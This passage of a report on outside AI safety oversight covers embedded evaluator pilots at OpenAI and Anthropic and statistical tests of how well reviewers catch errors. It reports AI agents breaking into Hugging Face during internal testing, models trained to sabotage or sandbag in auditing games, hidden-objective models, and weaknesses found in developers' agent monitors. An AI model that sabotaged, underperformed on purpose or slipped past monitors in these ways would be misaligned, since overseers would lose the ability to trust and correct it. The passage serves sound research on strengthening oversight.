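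A reviewer can at least tell readers whether the missing information matters. METR judged Anthropic's redactions by their scope, the reasons given, the balance between secrecy and public interest, and whether they affected any of METR's disagreements. In March, it accepted most of the five redactions but thought Anthropic could have released part of one passage with little downside. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment that involved Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions.

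Since the October agreement, METR has published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, one on 20 October and one on 5 November. Readers therefore waited two months or more for an outside opinion on either section.

### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

On 12 September 2026, Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators with employee-like access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced pilots with four organisations.

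| Assessor | What it will examine | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models covertly work against their developers | Whether training encourages such behaviour, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens in internal use and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it | Two reports, from which OpenAI can request redactions |
| Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models | Training runs, to find and correct unwanted behaviour | Some findings, although the work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
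| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that OpenAI's tests missed | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | A report on released models only |

In these pilots, reviewers examine models earlier than in most outside tests so far. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version, shortly before release, misses harm a model could do inside the company. For example, the agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during OpenAI's internal testing. Testing only the final version also reveals little about the developer's own controls, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model.

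Apollo Research will have six people working within OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They can consult code, training data and intermediate versions of models, but only for agreed models, periods and questions. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) reports that OpenAI may withhold information for reasons such as security or intellectual property, but has agreed not to do so simply because the information is unfavourable. Redactions follow the same rule and can cover the evidence behind a conclusion, but Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions.

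Under a separate rule, quoted by thezvi, Apollo can publish what employees tell the assessors only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. This prevents Apollo from publishing a rumour as fact. But some of the most useful things an employee could reveal, such as a warning given in a meeting, may have left no other evidence.

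Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms. Transluce staff will have six weeks of access, starting in early December, to a handful of models, their raw reasoning, selected tests and many past transcripts. OpenAI must approve each member of the team. Transluce can ask for more access, and it will report what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions.

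Transluce will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about such models. The public therefore won't learn about problems in unreleased models from its report, even though detecting problems before release is one of the main reasons to work inside a developer. The board's Safety and Security Committee, which can review release decisions, will get the complete report and could act on findings that the public never sees.

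### The dispute over "employee-like access"

Transluce says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI acknowledges that METR's assessment is narrower than the survey of misbehaviour METR had proposed. The pilots therefore don't fulfil Altman's pledge as he worded it, though they could lead to arrangements that do.

In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, says that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo may speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee who believes that managers are hiding a problem would have to accept that managers will know about the contact.

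OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It added that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that there is a process for getting statements from OpenAI about what they learn informally.

OpenAI can more plausibly claim to be keeping another promise, made in September when it and five other companies signed a voluntary White House accord that provides for outside auditors. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI said the pilots support its commitment under the accord to independent assessments of its safety controls. But thezvi notes that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he considers the main job of an embedded evaluator. Such an audit might have compared the alerts staff received before the Hugging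 Face break-in with the company's rules for stopping a test.

The dispute also involves three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed. All three had worked closely with the outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident, and one, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the investigators. According to thezvi, the stated reason for the dismissals was some form of inappropriate information-sharing in an outside safety collaboration. Korbak now describes Altman's pledge as an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wants to abandon quietly. Another of the three, Mikita Balesni, says that in his last week he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access that Altman had already promised.

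The three have reason to be critical, and their statements don't show whether the dismissals were justified. Even if the dismissals were justified, other employees may now hesitate to tell an assessor anything that isn't clearly permitted. OpenAI could reduce that hesitation by publishing a rule that protects employees who answer assessors' questions in good faith. METR's proposal that developers allow private interviews with staff would also help, because managers wouldn't know who had said what.

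### Who chooses and pays the reviewers

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that an independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say over so much of what assessors examine. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, but the terms that Transluce and Apollo published support much of the criticism.

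A developer can influence the result just by choosing the reviewer. Suppose five qualified organisations would object to the same weak safety case with probabilities of 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 70%. One chosen at random would object half the time, but a developer that picked the most lenient would face an objection only 30% of the time. This could happen without any pressure from the developer or dishonesty from the reviewer.

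The choice of METR is some evidence against this kind of selection, since METR had already criticised both companies in public. Using several assessors also helps if their projects overlap, but OpenAI's four mostly study different questions, so a lenient assessor's mistake might go unnoticed. A stronger safeguard would be to have someone other than the developer, such as a regulator or an independent board committee, choose the assessor from a list of qualified organisations.

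Payment is a limited problem in these cases. METR doesn't accept compensation for its evaluations, although developers give it access and tokens, according to its *Featured Research*. In August 2026, METR reported raising about $71 million in commitments over six months, so it is unlikely to need fees from developers. Transluce and its staff are taking no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, but OpenAI will cover computing costs and provide devices and a workspace.

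Reviewers who work for free still depend on developers for access, especially if they specialise in studying unreleased models. Commercial ties can also go beyond fees. thezvi cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's work for OpenAI's researchers may well make models safer, but thezvi compares it to contract work, so a board should not count it as an independent opinion on whether a model is safe.

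Apollo has worked with OpenAI before to test training methods meant to prevent models from scheming against their developers. That experience should help it find problems faster, but Apollo may also be slow to doubt methods it has already examined. OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. These would be more useful to outsiders if each final report listed the assessor's past and planned work with the company.

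### How much a small team can check

An assessor with full access still has limited time. Apollo's pilot has six people for about 17 weeks, or roughly 4,100 working hours, which makes it far larger than the six-day investigation of the Hugging Face incident. But at 50 hours per million tokens, those six people could read only about 80 transcripts of a million tokens each, while the Hugging Face investigation covered about 1,300 transcripts.

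The extra time lets assessors choose what to examine, follow up on surprises and run their own experiments, though they still won't be able to read everything. Within the training run it is studying, METR will be free to set its own priorities and revise its searches as it learns more. If OpenAI selected the transcripts instead, METR could miss a problem even after reading all of them.

A small team can also attack a safeguard directly, since one success is enough to show a weakness, though a failed attempt shows much less. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks trying to defeat some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring AI agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. In October, METR reported that one person from its staff and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had found a number of vulnerabilities in OpenAI's monitoring system,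 also in three weeks.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that assessors test specific safety claims the developer makes. Someone assessing the claim that "models have not attempted subversion during internal use" could first check which internal uses the monitors cover, then search those records and run tests to see whether the monitors would have caught an attempt. This lets assessors spend their limited time on the evidence that matters most for the claim. However, it lets the developer choose what they examine, so assessors also need some time for risks the developer hasn't mentioned.

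Apollo also warns that embedded evaluations may not achieve much if their findings have little influence on AI development decisions. The October agreement lets METR publish objections to Anthropic's findings, but that right doesn't oblige anyone to act on them. Transluce's planned follow-up in early 2027 should address this problem more directly, because it will have information on how OpenAI uses test results in release decisions. Until then, a developer could require the signatory to answer each significant objection in writing before release, and send both the objection and the answer to the board.

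## Testing whether the oversight works

Before relying on its reviewers, a board should know how many errors they catch and how many correct verdicts they wrongly overturn, because the break-even calculation for human review depends on both rates.

### Planted errors

A coordinator takes transcripts whose correct grade experts have agreed on, attaches a wrong machine grade to some of them, and mixes them into a reviewer's normal work. The catch rate is the share of these wrong grades that the reviewer corrects. Changing the grade is safer than editing the transcript, because an edit may leave traces. The coordinator must remove the planted errors before anyone calculates the model's score.

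Suppose a reviewer catches 14 of 20 planted errors, or 70%. Wilson's formula, a standard method for proportions, gives a 95% interval of

$$\frac{p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

where $p$ is 0.7, $n$ is 20 and $z$ is 1.96. The interval runs from 48.1% to 85.5%. The break-even catch rate in the earlier example, with a grader that is right 95% of the time and a reviewer who overturns 3% of its correct verdicts, was 57%. That figure lies inside the interval, so the test can't show that review beats the grader alone.

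| Planted errors | Caught | 95% interval for the catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14 | 48.1% to 85.5% |
| 60 | 42 | 57.5% to 80.1% |
| 80 | 56 | 59.2% to 78.9% |
| 320 | 224 | 64.8% to 74.8% |

Sixty planted errors would be just enough if the 3% rate of overturning correct grades were exact, but it is also an estimate. If a reviewer overturns 3 of 100 correct grades, the true rate could be anywhere from 1.0% to 8.5%, which puts the break-even catch rate between about 20% and over 100%. Allowing for uncertainty in both the overturn rate and the catch rate, the organisation would need about 3,100 test transcripts, some 400 with planted errors and 2,700 with correct grades, before the interval for the gain in accuracy excluded zero. A test made up only of planted errors would not measure how often reviewers overturn correct grades.

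Testing reviewers only on flawed work can make them look much better than they are. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) cites a study by Chelate and Heuer in which language models reviewing statistical scripts caught planted flaws almost every time but also flagged 17% to 50% of the correct scripts. If a grader is right 95% of the time, a person who overturned even 17% of its correct grades would add more errors than they could fix.

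### False threats in airport baggage

Many countries require airports to test baggage screeners with planted threats. A system called threat image projection inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag, and screeners find out afterwards whether they caught it. Under EU rules, screeners whose hit rate falls below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they resume work.

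*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) found an average hit rate of 88% at one European airport. Fifty-one screeners also rated 600 of the images for realism. After adjusting for the extra missed images in the sample, 34% had visible flaws or showed an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for threats projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% for those projected onto bags.

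If screeners recognise a fake, catching it is weak evidence of how they would do with a real threat. Suppose the reviewer who caught 14 of 20 planted errors recognised 7 of them as fakes and caught those only for that reason. That leaves 7 caught out of 13 convincing errors, or 54%. After each test, the coordinator could ask reviewers which cases they thought were planted and leave those out when calculating the catch rate.

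### Rare errors are easier to miss

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for tools in noisy images. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

Experts, too, miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers, according to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*. Six radiologists who read the same 100 cases in a session where half showed cancer missed a much smaller share. A reviewer who passes a qualifying test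 full of wrong grades may likewise miss a larger share of them in ordinary work, where perhaps 1 grade in 20 is wrong.

People are also more likely to miss types of target that rarely appear. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* analysed millions of searches in a smartphone game about airport screening. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

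Planting errors makes errors more common, so the test can change the performance it measures. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which students searched 250 displays for a letter that appeared in 10% of them. The students missed fewer real targets when the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that always contained a target. The benefit depended on how often the extra targets matched the real ones. If every planted error in an AI evaluation involves a file left open by mistake, reviewers may get better at noticing open files but not broken tools.

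A catch rate from a one-week test may therefore be too high for the rest of the year. Planting errors all year avoids that problem and may keep reviewers alert, but it can also make them too suspicious. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, added extra targets to raise prevalence from 4% to 44%, and compared this with having two people read every image. In their more realistic experiment, the added targets led people to find more targets but also raise more false alarms, and their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not convincingly improve.

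Simpler remedies have a mixed record. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) found that misses of rare targets could be easily reduced. Chen and Howe explain that letting people correct a hasty answer works for easy searches but not for difficult ones. All of these experiments used images, so an organisation would need to test whether the same effects occur when people read long transcripts, which is a different task.

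### Blind repeat review

A second blind reading, as in the schedule for 200 transcripts, also measures how consistent reviewers are. It uses errors that actually occur, so there are no fakes for reviewers to recognise. The main drawback is that it takes a second reviewer's time.

The two reviewers' findings can also help estimate how many errors both missed. Suppose later checks confirm 30 errors found by the first reviewer and 24 found by the second, with 18 on both lists. The first reviewer found 18 of the second's 24, which suggests a catch rate of 75%. If their misses are unrelated, there are about 30 × 24 / 18 = 40 errors in total. Together the reviewers found 36, so both missed about four.

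The estimate is too optimistic if both reviewers overlook the same errors. Chen and Howe cite evidence that when one searcher misses a rare target, the other tends to miss it too.

*LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) used blind review to check an automated judge. Two doctoral students in security labelled 50 randomly chosen findings without seeing the judge's decisions. They agreed with each other on all 50 and with the judge on 48. The 95% interval for their agreement with the judge is 87% to 99%. In both disagreements, the judge had rejected a finding that the students accepted. The researchers also did a larger check of every finding the judge had accepted and found one mistake. That check could not detect wrongly rejected findings, which were the only errors in the random sample.

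### Random assignment

A coordinator can test whether seeing the grader's verdict helps reviewers by randomly choosing which transcripts each reviewer reads with the verdict and which without. The coordinator then compares accuracy and reading time between the two groups of transcripts, and compares both groups with the grader alone. If reviewers chose when to see the verdict, they might ask for it mainly on difficult transcripts, which would make it look unhelpful.

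This method needs right answers for both groups and a lot of transcripts. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 90% to 93%, the organisation would need about 1,350 transcripts in each group. A small trial that finds no difference is therefore weak evidence that the advice has no effect. Reviewers can also learn from the grader's verdicts and apply those lessons to the transcripts they read without it, which shrinks the measured difference.

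In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), 71 auditors worked both with and without AI assistance. In the later stages of the assisted work, they often accepted the AI's assessments and draft reports with little change. A reviewer who accepts a polished draft can produce a better-looking report without finding more problems, so a trial should measure whether the conclusions are correct.

### Override logs

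An override log records each time a reviewer changed the automated grader's verdict, with the reason and any later evidence about which verdict was right. For yes-or-no verdicts, review improves accuracy exactly when more than half of the overrides are right. Checking this doesn't require knowing how accurate the grader or the reviewer is.

In the earlier example of 2,000 transcripts, the reviewer corrected 50 wrong verdicts and overturned 57 correct ones, so 47% of the overrides were right and accuracy fell. If the reviewer had caught 70 of the grader's 100 errors, 55% of the overrides (70 of 127) would have been right. Distinguishing 55% from the break-even rate of 50% with 95% confidence takes about 380 overrides, or roughly 6,000 transcripts of ordinary work. Someone has to determine the correct verdict only for those 380, preferably without knowing which verdict came from the machine.

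The log leaves out the errors that a reviewer accepted. If it contains very few overrides, the grader may be excellent or the reviewer may be approving everything. Planting errors for the reviewer to catch can help to tell which. Later evidence can also be one-sided, because an incident after release may expose a dangerous model that reviewers wrongly cleared, while the mistake of holding back a safe model may never be discovered.

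### Tracking stated probabilities

Reviewers can also give a probability with each verdict, which takes a few seconds. Comparing these probabilities later with the settled answers shows whether a reviewer is well calibrated. If they are, about 90% of the verdicts they give with 90% confidence will be right.

Suppose a reviewer states 90% confidence in each of 40 verdicts and 30 of them are right. The 95% interval for their accuracy is 60% to 86%, so 40 verdicts are enough to show overconfidence. Threshold findings are much rarer. A developer that made six a year would need almost seven years to collect 40, even if it eventually learned whether each one was right.

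A reviewer can be well calibrated without being able to tell cases apart. If 90% of transcripts deserve a pass, someone who gives every transcript a 90% chance of deserving one is perfectly calibrated without having read any of them. The Brier score, where lower is better, also reflects the ability to tell cases apart. That person would average 0.18, while a reviewer who gave 98% to every transcript that deserved a pass and 20% to the rest would average about 0.01.

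### Auditing games

An auditing game is a planted-error test for a whole investigation. One team trains a flaw into a model, and another team, which doesn't know what the flaw is, investigates the model. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran one with human teams in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Three of the four teams found the model's hidden goal, and the team that failed had no access to the model's internal workings or training data.

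People can play each game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* adds that recruiting enough experts for meaningful statistics is nearly impossible, whereas researchers can restart an AI agent from scratch as often as they like. The agent solved the same game in 13% of attempts, and in 42% when the researchers ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings.

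For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country. An AI investigator could make ten guesses per run, and one correct guess counted as success. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat access and in 58.0% with the best additional tool. Every model had a hidden behaviour, so these figures don't measure how often the investigator would report one in a model that had none.

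*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) compared an automated auditor with a person using its output. The researchers trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, but not to hide it, and added two benign models. Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, had two hours to study the results and classified all five models correctly. The auditor's own report and average scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs.

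The automated auditor had usually detected sabotage in individual transcripts, but this evidence was missing from its summary of thousands of transcripts. Bowman found the evidence by reading the transcripts with the highest scores for concerning or bizarre behaviour. A signatory who reads only the summary could miss a saboteur that the auditor had already detected.

Catching three out of three is encouraging, but three cases are too few to estimate the catch rate well. An auditor who catches only 37% of such models would still catch all three about 5% of the time. Three of the five models were saboteurs, a much higher share than anyone would expect in real audits, so the prevalence effect could make a real saboteur easier to miss. Treutlein and colleagues acknowledge that models trained to hide their sabotage or to recognise an audit would be harder to catch.

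*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) tested whether auditors could identify models that deliberately underperform. The paper acknowledges that it could not estimate a detection rate with ten models and one team of auditors, but it still concludes that people are better than automated agents at detecting such models. For now, these games are more useful for discovering how audits fail than for measuring how often they fail.

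### What developers have published

No AI developer appears to have published how often the people who approve its releases catch problems. Bowman's result is the closest, but it covers one person and five models.

Developers have published more about the automated monitors that pass suspicious transcripts from internal AI agents to human reviewers. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* identifies only two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, that have released information about this process. Both test their monitors with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts constructed to contain harmful actions. Anthropic reports how often the monitors flag these, but not how many get past later filters and reach a person. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged, but if employees notice only obvious cases, this is weak evidence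 that the monitor catches subtle ones.

GovAI recommends publishing the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review and the share of those that reviewers escalate. Suppose monitors flag 90% of attacks, later filters pass on 80% of those, and reviewers escalate 70% of what they see. The whole process then catches 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50%, of attacks, but a company that published only the monitors' flag rate would report 90%.
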